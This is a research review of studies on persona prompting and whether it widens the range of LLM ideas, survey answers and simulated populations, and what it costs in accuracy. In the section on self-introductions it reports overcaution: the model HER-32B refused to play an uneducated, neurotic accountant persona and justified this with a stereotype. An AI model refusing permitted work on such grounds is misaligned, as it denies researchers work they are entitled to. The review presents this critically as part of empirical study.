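In their second study, Deng and colleagues added chain-of-thought prompting to counter fixation. They also gave a version of the task to a new group of people, who first wrote ten short summaries and then revised them to be more distinct. After exclusions, 83 people remained, so the researchers cut every other group to 83 as well. The numbers of combinations were:

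| Source of the ideas | One idea at a time | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 184 |
| Default model | 85 | 152 |
| Model with ordinary personas | 190 | 240 |

Ordinary personas with chain-of-thought prompting produced 22% more combinations than people working in the usual way. The new prompt raised the slope from 1.023 to 1.354 for the default model and from 0.875 to 1.067 for ordinary personas. Even 1.354 is less than half the maximum of 3.

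The procedure did not help people, whose slope barely changed. Deng and colleagues compare this to the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, whereas a model can follow such an instruction. A simpler possible explanation is that some participants put their effort into adding detail, because they had to expand every summary to at least 75 characters and could keep any idea that already seemed unique.

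Chain-of-thought prompting had the model both plan its ideas and write all ten in a single answer, instead of writing them one at a time. To check how much this mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o revise ideas it had already written one at a time. Revising raised the default model's combinations only from 85 to 103, and those of ordinary personas from 190 to 203. With personas, the slope rose from 0.875 to 0.930, a change that could easily be due to chance.

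Most of the benefit seems to come from planning the ideas together in short form, since revising finished ones achieved little. Simply asking for ten ideas at once might account for part of it, but the study has no condition that tests this. The combined prompt also told the model to think about what the persona would value and how it would approach each idea, and this stronger emphasis on the persona may explain some of the rise to 240.

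Whether the model outdid people also depends on the measure. On a score based on each idea's embedding distance from the average of the others, people still scored higher than the combined prompt, 11.6 to 10.1. People's more varied wording raises their embedding score, so the count of combinations is probably the better measure here, but the model's lead over people is less certain than the improvement over the default model.

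### Newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both studies with two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same personas. The table uses the full samples of up to 990 ideas, so its figures for combinations are higher than those for groups of 83:

| | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combinations** | | | | |
| No persona | 208 | 89 | 63 | 68 |
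| Famous personas | | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas with chain-of-thought | | 264 | 274 | 263 |
| **Categories in ten first ideas** | | | | |
| No persona | 14.29 | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary personas | | 14.05 | 14.11 | 13.05 |
| **Slope** | | | | |
| No persona | 1.020 | 1.023 | 0.895 | 0.992 |
| Ordinary personas | | 0.875 | 0.680 | 0.816 |

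In both newer models, personas again made the pool of ideas much wider and each session narrower, and adding chain-of-thought prompting gave the widest pool. Without a persona, both models produced fewer combinations than GPT-4o.

GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas were especially narrow by default. Ten first ideas covered only 4.22 categories on average, and the lowest possible figure is three because even one idea covers at least three. Separate sessions nearly always opened with much the same kind of product. Ordinary personas raised the average to 13.05, so the model could produce a wider range.

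Deng and colleagues conclude that the problem is growing as models advance, and suggest that post-training for reliability and instruction-following may be responsible. Their evidence that it is growing is mixed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's.

Whether personas were famous or ordinary mattered less in the newer models. Ordinary personas led by 44 combinations with GPT-4o, but by only 26 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers tested the gap by shuffling whole sessions between the two groups, a sounder method than counting overlapping draws. They found that chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. In both newer models, the two groups' first ideas were about equally varied, and famous personas were slightly ahead on average distance.

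One possible reason is that newer models follow persona prompts more closely. A session with a famous founder as the persona may now stay within that founder's business, which makes its ideas differ more from those of other sessions but also narrows their range. Consistent with this, famous personas lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's slope to 0.815, almost exactly as much as ordinary personas did.

### Stories, slogans and unusual uses

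The fitness studies cover one kind of product. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested a mixture of personas on three other tasks: very short stories, slogans for a new smartphone, and unusual uses for everyday objects such as a shoe or a key. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models' answers with those of 87 story writers, 95 slogan writers and 109 people who suggested uses.

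Their personas were personality profiles with no biography. Psychologists often describe personality with five traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Setting each trait to one of two levels gives 32 profiles. The prompt told the model to write as a person with a given profile and to let the profile influence its creative choices, style and framing.

The researchers compare a model with people by means of the ratio

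ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H),

where κ_A is the average embedding similarity between two of the model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and κ_H is the same figure for people. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers differ from one another as much as people's do. The table gives the ratio without personas and then with them:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
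| Stories | 0.372 → 0.616 | 0.486 → 0.699 | 0.446 → 0.724 |
| Slogans | 0.179 → 0.927 | 0.673 → 0.960 | 0.660 → 0.926 |
| Unusual uses | 0.526 → 0.507 | 0.309 → 0.739 | 0.645 → 0.766 |

Personas raised the ratio in eight of the nine cases, although none reached 1. The largest increase, 0.749, was for GPT-5.4's slogans, which had been nearly identical without personas. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 increased that ratio by only 0.163. Personas did not raise the ratio for GPT-5.4's unusual uses, perhaps because it is hard to predict what someone would do with a shoe from knowing that they are outgoing.

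These results are weaker evidence of new ideas than the fitness studies, because the prompt explicitly asked for changes of style and the comparison relies on embeddings, which respond to style. For the default answers, Azad and Baten also compared one-sentence plot summaries. GPT-5.4's ratio was 0.509 on the summaries, up from 0.372 on the full stories, so part of its distance from people came from the prose. The researchers did not compare plot summaries of the persona stories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was in the plots.

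### When people write from a model's ideas

Personas might also affect what people produce with a model's help. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, some writers could see plot ideas that GPT-4 had generated from the same prompt. Raters considered these writers' stories more creative than those written without the ideas, but the stories also resembled one another more.

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated the experiment with ideas from ten personas. They built each persona from randomly chosen traits, including cultural background, thinking style and taste in books. As each persona, GPT-4o then wrote 30 three-sentence plots about an adventure on another planet.

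Pairs of plots by the same persona averaged 87.4 on a similarity scale that goes up to 100, and pairs by different personas averaged 82.9. Thirty plots from the original prompt averaged 91.0. However, GPT-4 wrote those thirty plots in separate runs, while GPT-4o wrote each persona's plots as a list, so the personas may not account for the whole difference.

The most distinctive persona was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean. In his plots, people bounced through air-filled streets and learned to communicate with aliens using balloon animals. The humour affects the tone, but communicating through balloon animals is also a new event in the story, so a persona's style cannot always be separated from its ideas.

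The researchers then asked people in Britain to write eight-sentence stories, and analysed 97 of them. One group had no help, another could ask for one plot from the pool of 300, and a third could ask for up to five. They measured how closely each story resembled the average of its group:

| Change in similarity compared with no help | Doshi and Hauser | Wan and Kalman |
|---|---|---|
| One plot available | +0.87 | −0.49 |
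| Up to five plots available | +0.72 | −0.36 |

Neither of the new figures differs reliably from zero, so the experiment does not show that the personas made the stories more varied. In one further analysis, the stories in the one-plot group were significantly less alike than those of unaided writers, but the difference was no longer significant when each story counted only once. The sample was small, so the experiment had about a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

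The results do count against a repeat of the earlier effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the new figures reach about +0.5 and +0.6, just below what Doshi and Hauser found. But no group in the new experiment received ideas from the original prompt, so the comparison is between two studies with different writers, models and sets of plots. Wan and Kalman also did not test whether the ideas still made the stories more creative, which was the reason for giving them to writers.

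### Is a new kind of product a new perspective?

The fitness studies are the best evidence here that personas change more than wording, because their categories don't depend on how an idea is phrased. A shift from devices that measure progress to products that bring people together reflects a different view of why people exercise, which is close to a difference in perspective.

However, the totals count combinations of the need a product meets, the part of fitness it serves and the form it takes. A smart mat and a smart shirt that both track progress could count as different combinations even though they assume users want the same thing. Personas and people both reached a total of 208, but they may not have found the same combinations. The model may have missed many of people's ideas and produced others instead.

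The personas may work by suggesting topics. A model asked for a fitness product as an ink chemist might propose a shirt whose dye changes colour with sweat. That idea is new, but it may come from the association between ink and dye rather than from anything a chemist believes or needs. Deng and colleagues treat a persona as a cue that moves the model's starting point, and think it doesn't matter whether a famous founder is really more creative. They did not test random words or topics without a persona, which would have shown whether the person matters.

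Even a detailed description of a person helps a model only a little in predicting how that person will answer new questions. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model real people's answers to more than 500 questions and had it respond as each of them in 19 new studies. The model's responses correlated with the real person's at 0.20 on average, compared with 0.08 when the prompt contained no personal information. What a model suggests when given a one-line persona, such as "you are an ink chemist", is therefore weak evidence of what a real ink chemist would suggest.

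This hardly matters to a company that wants more products to choose from, because it can list both a smart mat and a colour-changing shirt, and an idea can be useful wherever it came from. It matters more when the question calls for a judgement, such as whether a city should ban cars. A dairy farmer persona might add milk deliveries to the model's answer without otherwise changing its reasons or conclusion.

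## Which personas widen the range most, and at what cost in quality?

The fitness studies drew their ordinary personas at random from a collection of invented descriptions. Choosing personas more carefully might widen the range of answers further, so researchers have tried adding detail to each persona, picking personas that differ sharply from each other, and writing new ones. Others have measured how personas affect the accuracy and usefulness of the answers.

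### Does more detail help?

Kambhatla and colleagues took 100 detailed personas and cut each one down to its opening words. For example, a PR manager who knew about public relations strategy and press releases for influencers became simply "a PR manager". Two models then answered 100 creative-writing prompts as every persona of both kinds. To score the answers, the researchers repeatedly paired the prompts with personas at random. The table gives the n-gram diversity score, which is higher when answers share fewer phrases:

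| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.15 | 2.87 |
| Short persona | 3.23 | 2.85 |
| Detailed persona | 3.26 | 2.84 |
| No persona, length limit | 3.32 | 3.08 |
| Short persona, length limit | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 3.38 | 3.08 |

Personas made DeepSeek-V3's wording somewhat more varied, but not Llama's. DeepSeek-V3 is nearly ten times the size of the Llama model. In both models, short personas did about as well as detailed ones.

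The extra detail may not have changed the content much either. The average embedding similarity between DeepSeek-V3's answers with short personas and its answers with detailed ones was 0.79, which Kambhatla and colleagues interpret as high overlap in content. But they don't report the similarity between two answers by the same persona, and answers to the same request can score nearly as high when their ideas differ. They also found that answers were more alike when the prompt itself was longer. A persona probably has more influence on a short question than on one that already specifies what the answer should contain.

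### Choosing personas that lie far apart

Moon and colleagues consider the whole set when choosing personas. They used an embedding model to represent the descriptions of 997 invented personas as points in a space, and many of the points lay close together. The 997 descriptions amounted to about ten distinct personas by the Vendi score.

The researchers then chose five personas in two different ways. One method looks for a set S that covers the pool. For a given distance r, coverage is

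C(S) = (number of personas within r of some member of S) / (number of personas in the pool),

and the method finds the smallest r at which five personas can cover 90% of the pool. The other method looks for dispersion, which is the distance between the two closest members of the set:

D(S) = min d(p, q), over all pairs of different personas p and q in S.

It chooses the five personas for which this smallest distance is as large as possible.

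Suppose seven personas are spaced evenly along a line, from someone who never drives to someone who drives everywhere, and only two can be used. Selecting for coverage could give the second and the sixth, since every persona is then within two steps of a chosen one, while selecting for dispersion would give the two ends.

Both methods can choose only from existing personas, so Moon and colleagues also generated new ones at the edges of the pool. In each round, a model rewrote some existing personas using written feedback on how close each one's nearest neighbour was and how crowded its region was. The program kept a rewritten persona if it was clearly more isolated than its parent and in a sparser region, or if it ranked in the best quarter of the pool on both measures. This enlarged the pool to 1,869 personas, and the dispersion method picked five of them. None of these steps used information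 about the task, so the same five personas can be used for any question.

To test the personas, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, suggest unusual uses for seven everyday objects. For each object they collected five uses from each of the five personas, or five from each of five plain resamples. They also tried personas that a model had written specifically for the task:

| Personas | Spread of the answers | Originality | Categories per valid use | Usefulness, 1 to 5 | Valid uses |
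|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.42 | 10.79 | 0.288 | 4.30 | 98.4% |
| Five at random | 1.54 | 11.89 | 0.331 | 4.28 | 99.3% |
| Five furthest apart in the original pool | 1.96 | 12.00 | 0.357 | 4.23 | 98.6% |
| Five furthest apart after adding new ones | 2.53 | 13.61 | 0.431 | 4.08 | 98.5% |
| Written for the task | 3.46 | 15.46 | 0.561 | 3.59 | 93.0% |

Spread is the extent of the region that the answers' embeddings occupy, and originality is their distance from common uses of the object. With the newly generated personas, spread was 78.8% higher and originality 26.1% higher than with no persona. Compared with random personas, spread was 64.3% higher and originality about 14% higher.

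The rise in spread depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. They rescaled the embeddings to give more weight to directions in which answers usually vary little. Without the rescaling, spread rose by only 22% over no persona, and random personas produced most of that increase. The average embedding distance between two uses rose from 0.188 to 0.214.

The categories are better evidence because people sorted the uses by the kind of action and the property of the object involved, neither of which depends on phrasing. Generated personas produced about 50% more categories per valid use than no persona and 30% more than random personas. They therefore widened the range of ideas, and most of that gain came from the choice of personas.

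People still gave much more varied answers than the model. On the three objects with human answers, people's uses fell into 0.739 categories per valid use, compared with 0.411 for the model with generated personas and 0.284 for the model without a persona. But people were the least varied of the three by average embedding distance, even though embeddings had exaggerated their lead in the fitness studies.

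A control with nonsense personas gives another reason to distrust distances. The researchers replaced the content words of ordinary descriptions with invented words, then deleted any invented words that appeared in the answers. The remaining text had an average distance of 0.233, higher than with the generated personas, but only 69% of the uses were valid.

We can be less sure that spreading out the personas causes the answers to spread out. Across 14 sets of personas, the correlation between the two was 0.40 for unusual uses, with an interval that included zero, and 0.55 for five of the open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. But choosing personas for dispersion instead of coverage increased the distance between answers in all 12 matched comparisons. Personas chosen for coverage gave about the same spread of uses as random ones, so a set that represents the pool well is not necessarily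 good at producing ideas.

The researchers repeated each test five times, but always with the same five randomly drawn personas. A different draw might have done better or worse, and the study doesn't show by how much.

Usefulness fell steadily as the number of categories rose. The personas written for the task produced the most categories but the least useful suggestions, and each task would need a new set. A prompt that defined creative use and asked for it, without any persona, had a similar effect, giving 0.503 categories per valid use but lowering usefulness to 3.38. Adding the generated personas to that prompt raised the rate to 0.580 categories per valid use with no further loss of usefulness.

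A model rated usefulness, and its ratings agreed moderately with people's. On the *Artificial Hivemind* requests, the average similarity between answers was 0.946 without personas, 0.864 with randomly chosen personas and 0.798 with newly generated ones. The judge's quality ratings on these requests had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with people's, so the effect of personas on quality is largely unknown.

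### Writing personas to span a range of attitudes

Descriptions of a dairy farmer and an ink chemist can be far apart even if both people would say the same thing about car bans. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind spread personas out by their attitudes instead. They searched for a computer program that writes good sets of personas.

The process starts with a short description of a group, such as people who use food delivery apps in London. A model expands this into two or three dimensions on which members might differ, such as budget and diet, and writes a questionnaire covering these dimensions, with answers on a five-point scale. The program then writes 25 personas, first assigning each one a place on every dimension and then filling in the rest of the description. A model answers the questionnaire as each persona, with no memory of its earlier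 answers, and the average answer on each dimension gives the persona's position.

Six measures show how well the 25 positions fill the space of possible answers. They include the share of the space near some persona and the size of the largest gap. To improve the scores, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a model repeatedly edits a program and the versions that score best are kept. It ran for 500 rounds on 40 questionnaires, with ten more held back for the final test.

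Most of the best programs placed personas at evenly spread positions instead of leaving the choice to the model. They also replaced childhood memories with beliefs and everyday rules for making decisions, and gave examples of how the person would behave. Many wrote in the first person. This suggests that someone writing personas by hand may gain more from a sentence about how a villager weighs cost against convenience than from one about where the villager grew up.

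On the held-back questionnaires, personas from the best program covered 82% of the space. Personas drawn at random from a collection that matches US demographics covered 73%. Claude Opus 4.6 also rewrote the starting program once with the same goal, and personas from that version covered 65%.

Rating-scale answers have no prose style, so these scores avoid the main fault of embeddings. But the scores are partly circular. If a description says someone cares only about price and the questionnaire asks about price, an extreme answer shows that the model followed the description, not that the persona would bring anything new to an open question.

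Paglieri and colleagues therefore also tried the personas on two imaginary products. One was a $140-a-week meal delivery plan, and the other an assistant that proposes a standard plan for moving to London. Twenty-five personas at a time reacted to each, and a model extracted the problems they raised and grouped them into a list. The table gives the share of the list that each set of personas found:

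| Personas | Meal plan | London move |
|---|---|---|
| From the best evolved program | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| From Claude's rewritten program | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Matching US demographics | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| A name only | 15.7% | 46.9% |

The problems raised in the persona answers were substantive. They included the limited fridge space in shared flats and the need of some older customers to order by landline. For the move to London, they included deposits due before the first salary and visa dates that clash with school enrolment. These are similar to the villager's missed hospital appointment.

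The lead over Claude's version is small, and on the meal plan it is within the margin of error. The list contains only problems that a simulated persona raised, so it could omit what real customers would complain about most. The researchers also did not compare the personas with 25 repeats of a plain request for everything that could go wrong.

The researchers compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a personality questionnaire. The evolved program's personas reached 62.9% human coverage, compared with 51.5% for personas matching US demographics. A separate group of people, scored the same way, reached 91.1%. The search took about 25 million calls to a small model, but the finished programs are public and take little compute to run.

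### Do personas make answers less accurate?

Creativity tests, such as listing uses for a shoe, don't measure factual accuracy, which personas may reduce. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested expert personas on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one.

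On open tasks, the effect of personas on quality depended on the kind of work. When a model judge scored answers out of ten, long expert personas raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science questions by 0.60, but lowered them for coding by 0.65 and for the humanities by 0.20. In one example, a model correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but when told to act as a mathematics expert, it counted nine outcomes and got the answer wrong.

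Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. Most of their models were also small and old by current standards. The models trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning improved at reasoning, coding and science with any persona, which suggests that the longer prompt helped them rather than the expertise.

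In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that expert personas did less harm than in Hu and colleagues' results. They tested nine open models on 27 sets of questions with known answers, using one-line personas such as "You are an expert in biology". Performance improved or showed no significant change on 78% to 100% of the sets, depending on the model and the type of expert. The shorter personas may explain part of the difference, but even a very short persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, so the models and questions probably matter too.

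Details irrelevant to the question lowered performance more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues told the models that their name was, for example, Gustavo or Fatima, or that their favourite colour was green. In the worst case, performance fell by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers recorded the worst result from each group of names and colours, so some drop was likely by chance, but not one that large.

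This matters for anyone using personas to get variety, because the personas that add the most variety are full of irrelevant details. The dairy farmer persona helped to widen a list of fitness products, but it is no more relevant to a chemistry question than Gustavo is. *Bias Runs Deep*, a 2024 paper by Shashank Gupta and others, had already raised the related problem of implicit biases in the reasoning of models that answer as a persona.

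### Newer models and real requests

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, used requests in which real users had given a chatbot a role. They made two copies of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same checkable instructions to both, such as an exact number of sentences or a fixed closing phrase. A model judge then scored the expert depth of the answers, while a program checked whether they followed the added instructions. The table gives the change when the request included the role, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models:

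| | Expert depth | Following exact instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |

All eight models became much worse at following exact instructions. The gains in depth varied more between models and were largest for the four Qwen models, but the main judge was also a Qwen model. Judges from three other companies still found a gain on a sample of 200 pairs, and the gain remained after the researchers controlled for answer length.

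In one of their examples, a persona changed the substance of an answer. A user wanted Python code to help detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. Without a role, the model described a general method of prediction. When given the role of a data scientist, it added that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. This consideration is new, but it isn't specific to data science. The role may have made the answer more detailed without changing its point of view.

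Deeper answers also contained more details without a source. Ji and colleagues found 321 unsupported details in the largest Qwen model's answers in a role. About a third were statistics, and a quarter were named people or institutions. The difference from answers without a role was small and disappeared after they adjusted for length. They did not check whether the details were false.

### Which questions call for variety?

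Olea, Tucker and colleagues, in *Evaluating Persona Prompting for Question Answering Tasks*, link the benefit of a persona to how open the question is. They define openness by how many correct answers a question has and how many ways there are to express them. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. In one condition, the model first described an expert suited to the question and then answered as that expert.

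On four multiple-choice tests, this changed GPT-4's accuracy by no more than two percentage points. On questions that called for a short written answer, its average scores out of ten were:

| Questions | No persona | Expert written for the question |
|---|---|---|
| Financial and career advice | 7.22 | 8.12 |
| Mixed instructions and open questions | 5.69 | 6.49 |
| Brainstorming and creative writing | 6.50 | 7.14 |
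| Medical research | 8.36 | 8.66 |

The gain was largest for advice, which the researchers rated the most open-ended, and smallest for medical research, where the answer was usually yes, no or maybe. A fixed persona, an "incredibly intelligent researcher", helped much less on advice and lowered the score on the mixed questions.

These scores measure quality, not range. A model judge compared each answer with a single reference answer and rated how similar they were in meaning. One question asked for job ideas for a 62-year-old man with few qualifications, and the reference answer suggested driving a truck. An answer that suggested gardening would have scored poorly, even if the idea was good. The results show that an expert persona can bring an answer closer to what one person wrote, which is almost the opposite of broadening the range of answers.

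How open-ended a question is can still be a useful guide to when variety is worth having. There is one correct answer to how many passengers a city's trams carry each day, so a persona that changes it only introduces an error. But the city could reduce traffic in many good ways, so it is worth trying several personas in separate chats, even if a few of the suggestions are impractical. Variety also helps at the start of some questions with one correct answer, as when an engineer lists possible causes of a fault before testing them.

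A question like whether to ban cars calls for a range of considerations and positions, but each answer may contain facts that need to be right. If a retired-nurse persona says that 40% of rural patients would miss their appointments, the concern may be worth keeping even if the figure is invented. Someone should check the figure against a source before using it.

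## Do personas reproduce the range of views that real people hold?

Some market researchers and social scientists use personas in place of survey respondents. They describe many people to a model, have it answer the same questions in the role of each person, and treat the answers as poll results. A poll on car bans conducted this way is useful only if the simulated nurses, shopkeepers and students disagree as real ones do.

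Early studies gave reasons to doubt that personas reproduce the range of views real people hold. *CoMPosT*, a 2023 paper by Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang, introduced a way to measure caricature in simulated people. Hu and Collier found in 2024 that models answering as a persona do not always match people's behaviour. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson reported in 2025 that models make simulated members of an identity group sound more alike than real members do. Later work has largely confirmed these findings and has also found that a model can understate the differences within a group while exaggerating those between groups.

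### A population of 1,144 personas

Most tests of role-play check whether a single persona stays in character. Xiao and colleagues looked for what they call persona collapse, where many differently described personas respond in only a few ways. Testing one persona at a time can miss this, because each answer may seem convincing on its own.

They described each persona by 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, politics, hobbies, criminal record and personality traits. They drew 2,000 combinations and removed 856 that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. They kept unusual but possible people, such as a neurotic and disagreeable accountant.

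Four of the eight models were general-purpose, and four had extra training for role-play. A model playing each persona filled in the 44-item personality questionnaire, judged 131 moral scenarios and wrote three free-text self-introductions. Only the questionnaire had human answers for comparison, all from people in the United States.

### Coverage, uniformity and complexity

Xiao and colleagues treat each completed questionnaire as a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one for each statement. They use three measures to compare the cloud of points from people with the cloud from a model's personas.

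To calculate coverage, the researchers draw a ball around each person, just large enough to reach that person's k-th nearest human neighbour. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one persona:

Cov = (1/N) Σ 1[d(xⱼ, G) ≤ r_k(xⱼ)].

Here N is the number of people, d(xⱼ, G) is the distance from person j to the nearest persona, and r_k(xⱼ) is the radius of the ball around person j. The term in square brackets is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

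Uniformity is how evenly the personas spread over the region they occupy. Let A be the total distance from a set of random places in that region to the nearest persona, and B the total distance from an equal number of personas to their nearest neighbour. The score is

H = A / (A + B).

H is about 0.5 when the personas are scattered at random. If they sit in tight clumps, each one is close to its nearest neighbour, but most random places are far from any persona, so H rises towards 1. For example, if random places are on average 9 units from the nearest persona, and personas are on average 1 unit from their nearest neighbour, H is 0.9.

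Complexity is roughly the number of independent ways in which similar answers differ. A set of answers can have high coverage but low complexity, just as a line can pass through most of a cloud of points without filling it. In the researchers' illustration, such a line has a coverage of 0.89, although its points differ in only one way.

To detect this, the researchers measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Someone on a line who looks twice as far sees twice as many neighbours, while on a flat sheet the number grows fourfold and in a solid eightfold. If r_ℓ is the distance from a point to its ℓ-th nearest neighbour, the estimated number of dimensions around that point is

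LID = −1 / [(1/(k − 1)) Σ log(r_ℓ / r_k)],

where the sum runs from ℓ = 1 to k − 1. In a space of many dimensions, most of the k neighbours are nearly as far away as the farthest one. The ratios are then close to 1 and their logarithms close to 0, which makes the estimate large.

On the personality questionnaire, the scores were:

| | Coverage | Uniformity, H | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
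| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model came close to people on both coverage and complexity. Seven of the eight gave clustered answers that varied in about five to seven ways, compared with 14 for people. One of them, CoSER-Llama-8B, chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. The eighth, MiniMax-M2-Her, gave answers that didn't cluster, but they were close to those of almost no real people.

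When the researchers increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' answers gained little coverage or complexity and became more clumped. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports a similar pattern for surveys in several countries, where the error fell quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off.

Some of the missing coverage may come from the choice of personas. The personas lived in six countries, including Nigeria and India, while everyone in the human sample lived in the United States. A persona that answered exactly like a real Nigerian would add no coverage if no American in the sample answered that way. Xiao and colleagues argue that the American sample makes their estimate conservative, because the whole world's answers would be harder to cover. They may be right, but matching the personas more closely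 to the sample could also have raised the scores.

They partly addressed this by having Qwen3-32B answer with the profiles of the 2,058 real participants. The model's answers still formed separate clumps, while the people's spread out evenly. The evidence is a two-dimensional map of the answers, and such maps can exaggerate the gaps between clumps.

Extra training on personas reduced coverage, from 0.47 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B, which was trained on literary characters. Qwen3-32B's coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after training on personas, and a related model that also had reinforcement learning scored 0.38. Switching off Qwen3-32B's written reasoning left its coverage at 0.64, so the reasoning step does not seem to cause the narrowing.

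### Faithful personas exaggerate

Each persona's description included a low, neutral or high level of traits such as extraversion. Xiao and colleagues measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's score on the questionnaire. To measure how far apart the personas were, they used Cohen's d,

d = (average of the high group − average of the low group) / s,

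where s is the typical spread within a group. For example, suppose extraverted personas average 4.5 on a five-point scale, introverted ones average 1.5, and scores within each group typically vary by 0.3. Then d is 10, and the groups don't overlap at all.

All five models with a faithfulness above 0.9 had an average d between 7.7 and 13.7. Xiao and colleagues point out that groups of people usually differ on these traits by a d of 0.1 to 0.5, and that psychologists already call a d of 2 huge.

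This comparison overstates the exaggeration because those groups of people were not chosen for being high or low on the trait. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of people differ by a d of about 4.1. Compared with that difference, the most faithful models still put the two groups two to three times too far apart, while Qwen3-4B, at 4.2, was about right.

Xiao and colleagues' coverage scores don't show the trade-off between fidelity and diversity that they describe. The five most faithful models had an average coverage of 0.50, and the other three averaged 0.34. MiniMax-M2-Her followed its personas least, with a faithfulness of 0.41, and had the lowest coverage. Exaggeration, however, rises with faithfulness. A persona who is mildly worried about traffic may therefore sound like a campaigner if the model follows the description closely, but ignoring the description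 does not make the model's answers more human.

### What the self-introductions left out

When the models introduced themselves in character, they often left out part of the description. Averaged over the eight models, the share of introductions that stated an attribute was:

| Gender | Country | Politics | Age | Social class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 86% | 57% | 30% | 23% |

At most 42% of any model's introductions included the persona's social class. A set of such personas would look varied in gender and nationality but include little about money or status.

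The researchers counted keywords, so they missed class when a model conveyed it through a job or a neighbourhood. But their lists also included ambiguous words, such as "school" for age and "modest" for class, which inflated the low figures. They had no human introductions for comparison, and real people don't usually mention their social class when they introduce themselves. Leaving class out of an introduction matters mainly if class also stops influencing the persona's views, which a keyword count can't show.

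Comparing the three introductions by each persona also shows how much of the variety came from the persona. In MiniMax-M2-Her, differences between personas accounted for only 17% of the variation in features such as vocabulary, hedging and emotional words. The other 83% was noise between introductions by the same persona. In Qwen3-4B, the personas accounted for 51%, but 13.6% of the introductions opened with the same sentence pattern. Llama 3.1 8B's introductions followed the same eleven steps for every persona, from a greeting through family, job and hobbies to a philosophical reflection.

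Some models also rejected personas as implausible. HER-32B refused to play an accountant with no education, adding that high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit a stable career in accounting. The second reason is a stereotype about accountants, and the refusal removed one of the unusual personas the researchers had deliberately kept.

### Why politics barely changed the moral judgements

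In the moral scenarios, a narrator described a dilemma they had been involved in, and the model rated whether the narrator or the other people were in the wrong. The persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's ratings. In Qwen3-32B, the most conservative and most liberal personas' ratings clustered around the same neutral value on a sensitive question.

Much of this may be due to the prompt's wording, which described the model as "an impartial, third-person observer" and may have weakened the persona. Real people's politics may also have little effect on how they judge such disputes, but the study had no human ratings to test this.

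Some models gave much more varied moral ratings than others. On 17 of the 131 scenarios, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating whichever persona it was given, while CoSER-Llama-8B, whose answers to the personality questionnaire were the most clumped, used nearly the whole rating scale. But the researchers don't report repeated ratings by the same persona, so CoSER-Llama-8B's variety could be mostly random.

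A persona's political views may also show less when the question isn't openly political. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested five open models with personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. The models expressed political stances less consistently than happiness or occupation, largely because questions about everyday matters such as family and music gave them little opportunity to express political views.

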